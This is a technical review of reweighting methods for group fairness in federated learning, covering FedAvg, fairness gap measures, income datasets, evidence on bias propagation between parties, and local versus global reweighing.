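# Reweighting methods for group fairness in federated learning and their effect on each group's results

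## Federated averaging, demographic groups and measures of unfairness

Federated learning lets several organisations or devices train one machine learning model without pooling their data. Hospitals that may not exchange patient files, or banks that compete for the same customers, each train a copy of the model on their own records, and a server combines the copies. This report calls each participant a party, though many papers use "client". The finished model can still perform worse for women than for men, or for one racial group than for another. Reweighting methods try to correct this by changing how much a record, a group or a party counts in training. The standard training method already has weights of its own.

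### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, a review of 121 papers, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) found that research on demographic groups mostly treats institutions rather than phones as the parties.

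Here, a model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Suppose there are $K$ parties, where party $k$ holds $n_k$ records and all parties together hold $n$. One round runs as follows.

1. The server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to the parties that take part in the round. With phones this is a small random sample. With a few dozen institutions it can be everyone.
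2. Each party starts from $w_t$ and trains on its own records. It takes a small batch, works out which change to the parameters would lower the loss on that batch fastest, moves the parameters a short step that way, and goes on to the next batch, for a fixed number of passes through its data.
3. Each party sends its new parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$, to the server. The records stay where they are.
4. The server averages what it receives, and the result is the starting point of the next round:

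$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

The party's weight, $n_k/n$, is its share of all the records. Three banks with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a parameter is 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4 in their models after local training, its new value in the shared model is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32.

The choice of weights follows from what FedAvg tries to minimise, which is

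$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w),$$

where $F_k$ is the average loss on party $k$'s records. Multiplying an average over $n_k$ records by $n_k/n$ gives back the plain average over all $n$ records, so each record counts once, wherever it sits. McMahan and colleagues show that if every party takes a single step on its whole data set, the weighted average of the models is exactly the step that a centralized model (one trained on everyone's data pooled) would take. With many local steps per round the match is only approximate, but many local steps are the point of the method, because they save communication. They also add a second, less visible advantage of size. At a given batch size, a party with more records takes more steps per round, so its model can move further from the common starting point before the server applies any weight at all.

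Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not always give a usable model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks that recognise handwritten digits, training each network on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every round of FedAvg begins with the server sending out one shared model.

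The averaging formula does not use sex or race. The bank with 1,000 records has a weight of 0.1 even if it has most of the women. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021) point out in *FairFed* that the weights depend only on record counts, so the average favours large parties and any bias in the models they train.

### Measuring the gap between groups

A sensitive attribute is a feature, such as sex or race, that defines the groups being compared. A group is different from a party. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* that one party may hold records from several groups, as nearly any bank does.

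The usual example in this field is predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Researchers treat "yes" as the favourable prediction, as it would be if the prediction decided a loan application. Here is an invented test of such a model on 100 women and 100 men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Truly earn over $50,000 | 20 | 40 |
| … of whom the model predicts "yes" for | 10 | 28 |
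| Truly earn $50,000 or less | 80 | 60 |
| … of whom the model predicts "yes" for | 4 | 9 |
| True positive rate | 10/20 = 0.50 | 28/40 = 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 4/80 = 0.05 | 9/60 = 0.15 |
| Share with the favourable prediction | 14/100 = 0.14 | 37/100 = 0.37 |
| Accuracy | 86/100 = 0.86 | 79/100 = 0.79 |

The true positive rate is the share of actual high earners to whom the model gives the favourable prediction, "high earner". The false positive rate is the share of everyone else to whom it wrongly gives that prediction.

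The **demographic parity gap** ignores what people really earn and compares only the shares that receive the favourable prediction. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for that prediction, $Y$ for the true label and $A$ for the sensitive attribute. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, define the gap as the largest difference between any two groups $a$ and $a'$:

$$\Delta^{DP} = \max_{a,a'} \left| \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a') \right|$$

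In the table it is 0.37 − 0.14 = 0.23.

The **equalized odds gap** makes the same comparison among people with the same true label, and takes the larger of the two results:

$$\Delta^{EO} = \max_{a,a',y} \left| \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a', Y=y) \right|$$

The true positive rates differ by 0.20 and the false positive rates by 0.10, so the gap is 0.20.

The **equal opportunity difference** is the disadvantaged group's true positive rate minus the advantaged group's. Here, it is calculated only from people who actually earn over $50,000, and equals 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20. Zero means equal rates, and a negative value means the model is less likely to correctly identify women who earn over $50,000 than men who do.

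These measures can give very different results for the same model. Suppose someone closes the demographic parity gap in the table by giving the favourable prediction to 23 more women, all of them low earners. Now 37% of each group receives it and the gap is zero, but the high-earning women are no better off and the equalized odds gap is still 0.20. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised this objection to demographic parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, where they proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as alternatives. They argued that demographic parity permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other. They also objected that a model that made no mistakes would fail the test whenever the true rates differ. In the table, such a model would have a demographic parity gap of 0.20, since 40% of the men and 20% of the women are high earners,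 but a gap of zero on the other two measures. The case for demographic parity is strongest where people distrust the labels or want equal representation whatever the labels show.

Accuracy cannot replace any of these three measures. The invented model is more accurate on women than on men (86% against 79%), but it misses half of the high-earning women and less than a third of the high-earning men. When a gap closes, none of the measures shows whether women's rates rose or men's fell.

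Papers define unfairness measures differently, so comparing their figures directly can be misleading. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, add the two equalized odds differences instead of taking the larger, so their scale runs from 0 to 2 and the table's model would score 0.30. They also subtract the share of women who receive favourable predictions from the share of men who do, while Ezzeldin and colleagues do the reverse, so the same model would score +0.23 under one convention and −0.23 under the other. The abbreviation "EOD" can mean either the equalized odds difference or the equal opportunity difference. In a federation, a measure can also be computed on all parties' records together (global fairness) or on one party's records (local fairness).

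### Three things called fairness

A paper about "fair" federated learning may not concern demographic groups, such as women and men, at all. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, list seven notions of fairness in current use. One is equal results across demographic groups, usually called group fairness, which the measures above assess. Two others matter here because they are also called fairness and also lead to weights or to unequal treatment of parties.

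One kind of fairness is equal results across parties, often called client fairness or performance fairness. A shared model may work well for a big bank and badly for a small one. In the usual definition, as Taik and colleagues report it, one model is fairer than another if its accuracy or loss varies less from party to party. The method in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) pursues this by giving more weight to devices with higher losses, and it raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of devices without lowering the average. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) goes further and trains the model for any possible mixture of the parties' data, so that no party's results are sacrificed to improve the others'. This would also protect demographic groups if each party held records from only one group, but it gives no such assurance when parties hold mixed records.

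A model can be equally accurate for every party but not for every demographic group. For example, two banks each test the shared model on 100 applicants. Bank A has 50 women and 50 men, and the model is right about 35 of the women and 45 of the men. Bank B has 20 women and 80 men, and the model is right about 12 of the women and 68 of the men. Accuracy is 80% at both banks, so a method that equalises accuracy between parties has no gap to reduce. But the model is right about 70% of women and 90% of men at Bank A, and about 60% of women and 85% of men at Bank B.

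The other notion is collaborative fairness, or reward in proportion to contribution. FedAvg gives every party the same model. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (2020) objects that a party with poor data therefore receives as good a model as the party that contributed most, which may discourage businesses from joining. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020) measures fairness as the correlation between what parties contribute and what they receive, and its method gives them models of different quality. *Models of fairness in federated learning* (2021) expresses the idea as a bound on errors. If party $i$ contributes $n_i$ records and party $j$ contributes $n_j \geq n_i$, party $i$'s error may be at most $\alpha \cdot n_j/n_i$ times party $j$'s, for some constant $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the arrangement would count as fair even if a bank with 1,000 records had six times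 the error rate of a bank with 6,000.

Equal results across parties and reward by contribution therefore conflict, and neither directly addresses results for the women in the example. Even if Banks A and B received models whose quality was exactly proportional to the data they contributed, the women at both banks could still fare worse than the men.

### Two income data sets

Most tests of reweighting for women and men use the Income-Sex task, in which a model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 and sex is the sensitive attribute. The data come from one of two sources.

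The older is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), which has 48,842 records with 14 features each, such as age, education, occupation and weekly hours. The repository lists the source only as the 1994 Census database. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to a supplement of the Current Population Survey, a US Census Bureau household survey, and counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that had used them. Le Quy and colleagues report 32,650 men and 16,192 women, with about one person in four a high earner. Many researchers drop the 3,620 records with missing values, leaving 45,222, so two papers that both name Adult may not use the same data.

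Adult's main weakness for studying women's results is its income threshold. In 1994, $50,000 was the 89th percentile of women's income, against the 76th for the population as a whole. A model that answered "no" for every woman would be right about nine times in ten, with a true positive rate of zero. Ding and colleagues found that a standard logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, reaches 92.7% accuracy on women and 85% overall, the same pattern as in the invented table. The percentile also implies that the whole set has fewer than 2,000 high-earning women. If they are split evenly among ten parties, each party has fewer than 200 for both training a model and estimating a true positive rate, so small differences between methods on Adult deserve suspicion. The threshold also affects how much accuracy a model appears to lose when the gaps between groups are closed. Ding and colleagues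 found a considerably larger loss with a threshold of around $25,000 than with $50,000.

Adult also has no natural parties, so researchers create them by dividing the records and decide how many women each party has. Taik and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed evaluate their methods on such artificial divisions, and only a few use the newer alternative.

That alternative is ACSIncome, which Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult, using data from the American Community Survey, a much larger, mandatory survey. The 2018 version has 1,664,500 records with 10 features, for people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and earned at least $100. The threshold is again $50,000, but a quarter of a century later many more people exceed it, so predicting that nobody does is right only 63.1% of the time, against roughly 75% on Adult. The records divide naturally into the 50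 states and Puerto Rico. Ding and colleagues showed that a model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity between racial groups in one state may violate it in another.

Chang and Shokri make each of the 51 places a party but give every one 1,000 training records, so each party's weight is 1/51 and California counts for as much as Wyoming. This combines realistic populations with unrealistic party sizes, which matters when evaluating a method promoted as correcting for the dominance of large parties.

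### Where a weight can act

The quantity that FedAvg minimises has room for other weights than its own. Write it with a factor $r_i$ on the loss $\ell_i$ of each record and a factor $p_k$ on each party, where $D_k$ is the set of party $k$'s records:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \, \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in D_k} r_i \, \ell_i(w)$$

FedAvg sets every $r_i$ to 1 and every $p_k$ to $n_k/n$. A **record weight** changes $r_i$ for single records, so it can change the weight of high-earning women without changing that of other women. A **group weight** multiplies a group's total loss, so it raises or lowers the weight of all women together, whatever they earn. A **party weight** changes $p_k$ when the server averages the models, so it scales the weight of women and men at one bank by the same factor.

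## How plain averaging passes bias from one party to another

A party that joins a federation usually gets a more accurate model than it could train alone. Chang and Shokri asked in 2023 whether that model is also fairer, and whether a party whose own model has a small gap between groups can end up with a larger gap because of the other parties.

Their main experiment uses the 51 equal-sized census parties, each with 1,000 training records and 2,000 test records. The three tasks are predicting high income, employment, and public health insurance. The model is a small neural network with one hidden layer, trained for 200 passes through the data. In the federated version, every party takes part in every round, and the server averages the parties' models after each pass. A fourth task is predicting a person's age category from a photograph, using CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs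 that the researchers assign to the parties at random.

For each task they compare the centralized model, the FedAvg model and standalone models, which each party trains on its own records alone. They measure each gap on each party's own test records and average over the parties, so these figures measure local fairness. Here are the equalized odds gaps, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

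| Task and attribute | Standalone | Centralized | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income-Sex | 0.146 (0.007) | 0.177 (0.030) | 0.198 (0.007) |
| Income-Race | 0.506 (0.026) | 0.478 (0.013) | 0.514 (0.021) |
| Employment-Sex | 0.092 (0.004) | 0.059 (0.005) | 0.059 (0.003) |
| Employment-Race | 0.374 (0.023) | 0.243 (0.010) | 0.237 (0.003) |
| Health-Sex | 0.042 (0.003) | 0.034 (0.002) | 0.029 (0.005) |
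| Health-Race | 0.226 (0.013) | 0.170 (0.021) | 0.161 (0.021) |
| CelebA-Sex | 0.219 (0.010) | 0.222 (0.024) | 0.264 (0.012) |

On the Income-Sex task, joining raised average accuracy from 0.738 to 0.785 but widened the gap by about a third. The demographic parity gap grew by a similar proportion, from 0.167 to 0.217. On the employment and health tasks, joining improved accuracy and narrowed the gap for both sex and race. Of the seven cases, the gap shrank in these four and clearly grew in two. In the seventh, Income-Race, the rise is well within the spread between runs. Chang and Shokri state in their abstract that bias is higher in federated than in centralized training, which is true of three rows in the table. In the other four, the FedAvg gap is equal to or slightly smaller than the centralized one.

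Differences between the parties' data may explain some of this. The mix of women and men, and of high and low earners among them, varies a lot between states in the income data and much less in the other two census tasks. If bias spreads from some parties to others, it should do so mainly where their data differ. But CelebA doesn't fit this explanation, because the gap grew even though the photographs were assigned at random, which makes the parties alike.

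The result does not depend on the exact averaging method. Chang and Shokri repeated the income experiment with five alternatives to FedAvg, and four of them gave Income-Sex gaps between 0.199 and 0.203. The fifth, Scaffold, gave a gap of 0.099, but its accuracy of 0.695 was lower than that of the standalone models, so it is not a good remedy.

### The evidence that bias spreads

Chang and Shokri call a party more biased the larger the gap of its standalone model. To find out what each party does to the others, they recompute the average in every round without party $i$'s model and check how the gap on party $j$'s test records changes:

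$$I_{i,j} = \sum_{t} \left[ \Delta(\theta_{t,-i}, D_j) - \Delta(\theta_t, D_j) \right]$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the average of all the local models in round $t$, $\theta_{t,-i}$ is the average without party $i$, and $\Delta(\cdot, D_j)$ is the gap on party $j$'s records. A negative total means that leaving party $i$ out would have narrowed party $j$'s gap, so party $i$ widened it. On the income task, using the demographic parity gap, the more biased parties tended to widen other parties' gaps and the less biased ones tended to narrow them. The correlation was strong, and the harm from the five most biased parties accumulated throughout training.

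This is good evidence about which parties pull the shared model in which direction, but it has two limits. Each removal lasts for one round only, since the next round starts from the full average again. The total therefore does not tell us what party $j$'s gap would have been if party $i$ had never joined. The measure is also relative. With 51 equally weighted parties, leaving out party $i$ moves the average by

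$$\theta_{t,-i} - \theta_t = \frac{\theta_t - \theta_t^{i}}{50},$$

where $\theta_t^i$ is party $i$'s local model, and these movements add up to exactly zero over the 51 parties. If the gap responds roughly in proportion to such small movements, the influences on any one party also add up to about zero. Some parties will then look harmful and others helpful even in a federation where joining narrows everyone's gap.

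Within a round, the gap widened when the most biased party trained the shared model on its own records, and averaging then narrowed it again. For the least biased party, local training narrowed the gap and averaging undid the improvement.

Chang and Shokri traced this to the model's reliance on sex, one of its input features. They used integrated gradients, which divides the difference between two predictions among the input features. They compared the prediction for each person with the prediction for a reference person of the opposite sex and average age, working hours and so on. In the models they examined, sex contributed more than any other feature. It raised the predicted chance of a high income for men and lowered it for women, while the other features contributed about equally for both. Local training increased the contribution of sex at the most biased party and reduced it at the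 least biased party.

The spread of bias is also visible in the parameters. Each input feature has its own parameters in the network's first layer, and the larger they are, the more that feature can affect the prediction. The most biased party's local training enlarged the parameters for sex relative to the rest of the layer, and the server then averaged the enlarged values into every party's model. Across all parties, though, a party's standalone gap correlated only moderately with the size of these parameters.

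Finally, they took the finished FedAvg model and rescaled the parameters attached to sex, which they count as 104 of 1,792. (The count is a little puzzling, since each input connects to 32 neurons and 104 is not a multiple of 32.)

| Factor applied to the sex parameters | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.198 | 0.217 | 0.785 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.779 |
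| 10 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Rescaling other first-layer parameters had no significant effect on the gap. Together, these tests make it very likely that most of the FedAvg model's gap comes from its direct use of sex. They do not show that averaging is the cause, because a centralized model with sex among its inputs also has parameters for sex, and shrinking them would presumably narrow its gap too.

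### How much of the rise comes from averaging

The centralized model is the right comparison because it learns from the same 51,000 records without averaging models. On Income-Sex, the gap rises by 0.052 from the standalone to the FedAvg models, and 0.031 of that increase (60%) also appears in the centralized model. Federated training itself therefore accounts for at most the remaining 0.021.

Even that remainder could easily be chance. The centralized figure has a standard deviation of 0.030 over five runs, so the difference between 0.177 and 0.198 is only about one and a half times its standard error of 0.014. The difference in the demographic parity gap is smaller but clearer. FedAvg's 0.217 exceeds the centralized 0.203 by about three standard errors, so federated training probably does widen the gap, but over 70% of the rise from the standalone 0.167 again occurs with centralized training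 too.

Pooling records widens the gap between women and men on income, plausibly because sex helps to predict income in these data and a model with 51,000 records can learn this more reliably than one with 1,000. On employment and health, the centralized model's demographic parity gaps by sex are only 0.040 and 0.015, so there is much less difference to learn, and more data may mainly remove random errors that happened to fall unevenly on the two groups. This conjecture would explain both the wider gap on income and the narrower gaps elsewhere.

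CelebA is stronger evidence against federated training. FedAvg's gap of 0.264 is about three and a half standard errors above the centralized 0.222, and photographs have no column for sex. But the parties received photographs at random, so there is little reason to think that a few biased parties passed their bias to the rest. Instead, something about training separately and averaging seems to have widened the gap among similar parties.

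Chang and Shokri conclude from strong correlations that joining helps more biased parties at the expense of less biased ones, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The correlations, with p-values below 0.0001, are between each party's standalone gap and its "fairness benefit", which is the standalone gap minus the FedAvg gap, so the standalone gap is part of both quantities. If the shared model has a gap of 0.20 at every party, a party whose standalone gap was 0.30 gains 0.10, a party that started at 0.05 loses 0.15, and the correlation is perfect no matter where the 0.20 came from.

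It is possible to estimate how large this effect is. An appendix table gives standard deviations of 0.071 for the standalone gap and 0.05 for the FedAvg gap on Income-Sex. The caption describes these as differences between runs, but they are far larger than the 0.007 reported for the same averages elsewhere, so they are probably differences between parties. If so, and if a party's two gaps were completely unrelated, the expected correlation would be

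$$\frac{0.071}{\sqrt{0.071^2 + 0.05^2}} \approx 0.82.$$

The p-values test against a correlation of zero, which is the wrong comparison. The plot still describes who gains and who loses when everyone receives the same model, but it cannot identify the cause. The leave-one-out analysis provides better evidence about the cause because it compares a party's standalone gap with changes measured almost entirely on other parties' records.

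Using sex as an input also limits how far the mechanism generalises. Chang and Shokri point out that rules may forbid this, and that features correlated with the sensitive attribute could then carry the bias, as a postcode can stand in for race. They leave that case to future work. Without sex as an input, there would be no small set of parameters to inspect or shrink, and the scaling test could not be run.

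They also tested a medical task, classifying images of skin lesions from four centres. At every centre, the gap in accuracy between women and men was larger with FedAvg than with standalone models, and at one it rose from 0.06 to 0.13. But the shared model was also 6 to 18 percentage points less accurate than the standalone models at every centre, and its results varied widely between runs. Federated training largely failed on this task, so the results provide little evidence about bias spreading through a shared model that works.

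### Later tests and conflicting findings

Researchers often cite bias propagation as established. For example, *FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a known harm of federations whose parties have different biases. Far fewer studies test it directly, and the closest to a replication gives a very different figure for income.

*When the Server Steps In* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used FedAvg on the same census tasks with the same 51 parties, as a baseline for its own debiasing method. Its Income-Sex equalized odds gap is 0.061, less than a third of Chang and Shokri's 0.198, and its demographic parity gap is 0.093 instead of 0.217. For the other two tasks, employment and health, the accuracies suggest that Yu and colleagues' labels are swapped. If so, the two studies agree closely on these tasks, with gaps of 0.056 against 0.059 for employment and 0.026 against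 0.029 for health.

The reason only income differs is unclear. Yu and colleagues trained for 100 rounds with batches of 64 records, while Chang and Shokri used 200 passes with batches of 32, and Yu and colleagues' income model was less accurate (0.749 against 0.785). Both studies kept sensitive attributes among the features, so that does not explain the difference. The two studies may have prepared the income data differently. Chang and Shokri's appendix describes ACSIncome, but a footnote names a reconstruction of the older Adult data, which would be too small to give 51 parties 3,000 records each. Yu and colleagues do not report standalone or centralized gaps, so their rerun casts doubt on the size of the FedAvg gap but does not test whether joining the federation widened it.

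Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025), in *Benefits of the Federation?*, addressed two limits of the original set-up by leaving sex, marital status and race out of the inputs and allowing each party up to 20,000 training records. They used 20 states and removed records to make ten states more unequal by sex and ten by marital status. When each state could also train a local model with its own fairness correction, joining a federation narrowed the gap for only some states, and more states gained in accuracy than in fairness. This result resembles the Income-Sex pattern, but it is not a replication either, because the federations used three fairness methods instead of plain FedAvg. They recommend that a party always compare the shared model with a fair model it has trained locally, which seems sensible whatever the cause of the gap.

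Researchers also disagree about what happens when parties have opposite biases, for instance when one party's model favours men and another's favours women. *FADE* (Bendoukha, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2025) finds that such biases can cancel out in the average and leave a fairer model. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns large general-purpose models that parties adapt to their own data, warns that conflicting updates can instead interfere and produce more bias than any single party has.

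Averaging can cancel the parties' biases or amplify them. Let $g_k$ be the signed gap of party $k$'s model on some fixed set of records, positive if it favours men, and let $p_k$ be the party's weight in the average. If the gap changed in strict proportion to the parameters, the averaged model's gap would be $\sum_k p_k g_k$. With equal weights, gaps of +0.20 and −0.20 would then cancel, and the average could never be worse than the worst party. Amplification is possible only because neural networks depart from this proportionality, particularly after long local training. When the parties are states and the models predict income, there is probably little to cancel, since models in nearly every state are likely to favour men.

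Chance differences between training runs complicate all of these comparisons. In *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) retrained FedAvg 400 times per configuration, varying the random starting point, the number of rounds and how many parties took part in each. They examined 50 income models whose overall accuracy was within 0.004 of a baseline's. The demographic parity gap by sex still differed from model to model, and the range of gaps differed from party to party. Chang and Shokri's main figures are fairly stable because they average over 51 parties and five runs. Their account of what happens during local training is more sensitive to chance because it follows only one party at each extreme.

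One response is to let models differ between parties. Chang and Shokri suggest that a party should not let the shared model completely overwrite its own. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024) found in *Enhancing Group Fairness in Federated Learning through Personalization* that adapting models to each party can improve local fairness, even when the adaptation is meant only to improve accuracy.

Reweighting keeps the shared model but changes its inputs, and the best place to apply weights depends on where the gap comes from. If a few parties add most of the bias, the server can lower their party weights, or those parties can reweight their records so that local training no longer increases the model's reliance on sex. Correcting for party size would not have helped here because the parties were equally large. If most of the gap is present in the pooled data, as the centralized result for Income-Sex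 suggests, lowering a few party weights can remove only a small part of it, and record or group weights have to change what every party learns. Chang and Shokri's trial of reweighing narrowed the targeted gap for both sex and race, which is compatible with either explanation.

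## Weights on records, set by each party or for all parties together

The best-known record weights come from reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders designed for a single pooled data set (*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, 2011). Reweighing leaves the labels unchanged and gives each record a weight that depends only on the person's group and label, so that group and label are statistically independent in the weighted data.

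### How reweighing computes a weight

Let $P(s)$ be the share of records that belong to group $s$, $P(y)$ the share with label $y$, and $P(s,y)$ the share with both. If group and label were independent, the share with both would be $P(s)P(y)$. The weight is this expected share divided by the observed one:

$$W(s,y) = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}$$

Multiplying each observed share by its weight gives $W(s,y)\,P(s,y) = P(s)P(y)$, so group and label are independent in the weighted data, and the same share of women and men are high earners. Summing over the groups gives $P(y)$, so the overall share of high earners stays the same. Summing over the labels gives $P(s)$, so women and men each keep their original total weight, and reweighing only shifts weight between high and low earners within each group.

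Kamiran and Calders illustrate this with ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women succeeded. Successful women get a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5, unsuccessful women 0.67 and successful men 0.75. The one unsuccessful man gets a weight of 2, because there would be two unsuccessful men if success were independent of sex.

In a federation, the shares can be computed from one party's records or from all parties' records together. Suppose Party A has 600 men and 400 women, and Party B has 200 men and 800 women.

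| | Party A: records | Local weight | Party B: records | Local weight | Both: records | Global weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning women | 60 | 2.00 | 200 | 1 | 260 | 1.27 |
| Other women | 340 | 0.82 | 600 | 1 | 940 | 0.93 |
| High-earning men | 240 | 0.75 | 50 | 1 | 290 | 0.76 |
| Other men | 360 | 1.17 | 150 | 1 | 510 | 1.14 |

At Party A, 30% of all records belong to high earners, so if income were independent of sex, there would be 120 high-earning women. There are only 60, so each gets a local weight of 120/60 = 2. At Party B, a quarter of each sex are high earners, so every local weight is 1. In the pooled data, 27.5% are high earners, so independence would mean 330 high-earning women. There are 260, so each gets a global weight of 330/260, or about 1.27. Local weights remove the gap between the sexes in each party's labels, and global weights remove it in the pooled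 labels, but usually neither set does both.

Both kinds of record weights fit into FedAvg without any change to the party weights. With global weights, however, the way each party averages its loss matters, because the weights add up to about 982 at Party A and 1,018 at Party B, although each has 1,000 records. If each party divides its weighted loss by its number of records, FedAvg's usual average equals the pooled weighted loss exactly. If the software divides by the sum of the weights instead, Party A's records count about 2% too much and Party B's about 2% too little. The error is small here but grows as the parties differ more.

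### The first federated tests

*Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning* (Abay, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced both versions. In the local version, each party computes its weights before training and shares nothing extra. In the global version, each party sends the server its count for every combination of group and label, with some noise added for privacy. The server adds up the counts, computes one set of weights and sends it to all parties. Abay and colleagues tested the global version only with this noise, so any difference between the two versions in their experiments could be due to the noise. The results below are all for local weights.

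They used Adult and COMPAS, a dataset of 7,215 criminal defendants for predicting who will reoffend. In COMPAS, the favourable prediction is that someone will not reoffend, and women are the advantaged group. The model was a logistic regression with L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters. For Adult, they kept only sex, race, age and education as inputs, and grouped age and education into bins.

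They averaged each result over three runs and judged it on four measures, each with a range of acceptable values taken from earlier work. The measures are the signed demographic parity gap, the equal opportunity difference, the average of the differences in true and false positive rates, and the ratio of the groups' shares of favourable predictions.

**Similar parties.** Abay and colleagues first divided Adult among eight parties with 4,884 records each and the same mix of people. Local reweighing brought all four measures into the acceptable range for both sex and race, and accuracy hardly changed. It also brought most of the measures into range when they divided COMPAS among five parties of 1,154 records. Adding a fairness penalty to each party's loss narrowed the gaps less than reweighing and reduced accuracy more, but gave more stable results.

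Theory predicts success with similar parties. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model's global demographic parity gap is at most its largest local gap plus a term for how much the parties' mixes of groups differ. That term is close to zero when the parties are alike.

Abay and colleagues then had only two of the eight Adult parties, or one of the five COMPAS parties, apply the weights. They report that this still had a large effect on the shared model's bias, and conclude that local reweighing does not need every party's cooperation.

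That effect is larger than expected from the weights alone. When a fraction $q$ of otherwise identical parties reweigh, the gap in the weighted labels across all parties shrinks to $1-q$ times its original size. In Adult, about 30% of men and 11% of women are high earners, a difference Kamiran and Calders put at 19.45 percentage points. Reweighting at two of eight parties would reduce it to about 14.6 points. The tiny model may explain the larger effect. It has so few inputs that many people have identical features and get the same prediction, so a slight change in the parameters can change the prediction for all of them at once.

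Abay and colleagues also tested two parties with 3,735 records each, one with more men and the other with more women, in splits of 85–15, 99–1 and 100–0. With the 100–0 split, local reweighing had little or no effect on the gap, because when everyone at a party is the same sex, $P(s)=1$ and $P(s,y)=P(y)$, so every weight is 1. With the other two splits, local reweighing brought most measures into the acceptable range. Abay and colleagues conclude that it works if a party has at least 1% of either group.

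This conclusion needs some caution because 1% of a party's 3,735 records is about 37 people. If the 37 women at the mostly male party are typical of Adult, about four of them are high earners, and reweighing gives each of those four a weight of about 2.8. The weights of the 3,698 men barely change. Local reweighing would then reduce the gap in the pooled labels from 19.5 points to about 9.5 with the 85–15 split, but only to about 18.7 with the 99–1 split.

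It may have worked with 99–1 because FedAvg departs from the pooled loss when parties train for a long time between averages. Each party's model then learns from data where sex and income are unrelated, so each may come to rely little on sex, and their average would too. The result could also be due to chance. Abay and colleagues put the standard deviation between runs at about 0.2 for three of their measures, so a three-run average has a standard error of about 0.12, which is more than half the gap in Adult's labels. The fourth measure, the ratio, varied more. In one 85–15 test it averaged 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.55, and they advise against relying on it.

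They also tried five parties whose share of records from the disadvantaged group ranged from 10% to 90%. Local reweighing remained effective whether each party had 2,000 records or their sizes ranged from 500 to 2,000. The evidence that local reweighing works is reasonably good when parties are similar and each has plenty of people from both groups. The 99–1 result is too fragile to rely on without a replication.

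### What reweighing takes for granted

Reweighing balances labels across groups, but the demographic parity gap is measured on predictions. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) states the assumption that connects them: if predictions roughly follow the labels, and labels are independent of the group in the training data, predictions will probably be too.

The weakness of reweighing is that it adjusts only the training records, while the finished model is applied to an unweighted population. Suppose a model trained on Party A's weighted records gives the favourable prediction to 60% of high earners and 10% of everyone else, for women and men alike. In the weighted data, 30% of each sex are high earners, so 25% of each sex receive the favourable prediction. In Party A's real population, 15% of women and 40% of men are high earners, so 17.5% of women and 30% of men receive it. The demographic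 parity gap is therefore 12.5 points even though reweighing worked as intended, while the equalized odds gap is zero.

Kamiran and Calders' tests on Adult are consistent with this. Reweighing narrowed the demographic parity gap but generally did less well than two more intrusive methods, one that changes the labels of borderline records and one that duplicates or removes them. With a decision tree, the second method cut the gap from 16.5 to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Leaving sex out of the tree's inputs did not help (the gap was 16.7 points), because other features are correlated with sex.

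Whether a model should aim to match the labels depends on where they come from. Adult's labels record what people earned, which may reflect discrimination by employers but is not itself a mistake in the data. The labels in a bank's files may be past decisions by loan officers. If those officers wrongly rejected some women, reweighing leaves the wrong labels in place and lowers the weight of those women's records, as it does for all rejected women. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process, but they keep it as the aim because any alternative would require assumptions about which labels are wrong.

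They also assume that the finished model should not use the sensitive attribute for prediction, since this could be reverse discrimination. Abay and colleagues, however, kept sex and race as inputs. Kamiran and Calders tested models with and without the sensitive attribute on the Adult dataset and got very similar results.

The weights also stay fixed throughout training. They depend only on counts, so they do not adjust if the model still makes many more mistakes about high-earning women than about high-earning men. *ABCinML* (2022) recalculates the weights for each new batch of data, which helps when the population changes over time, but these weights still do not depend on the model's errors.

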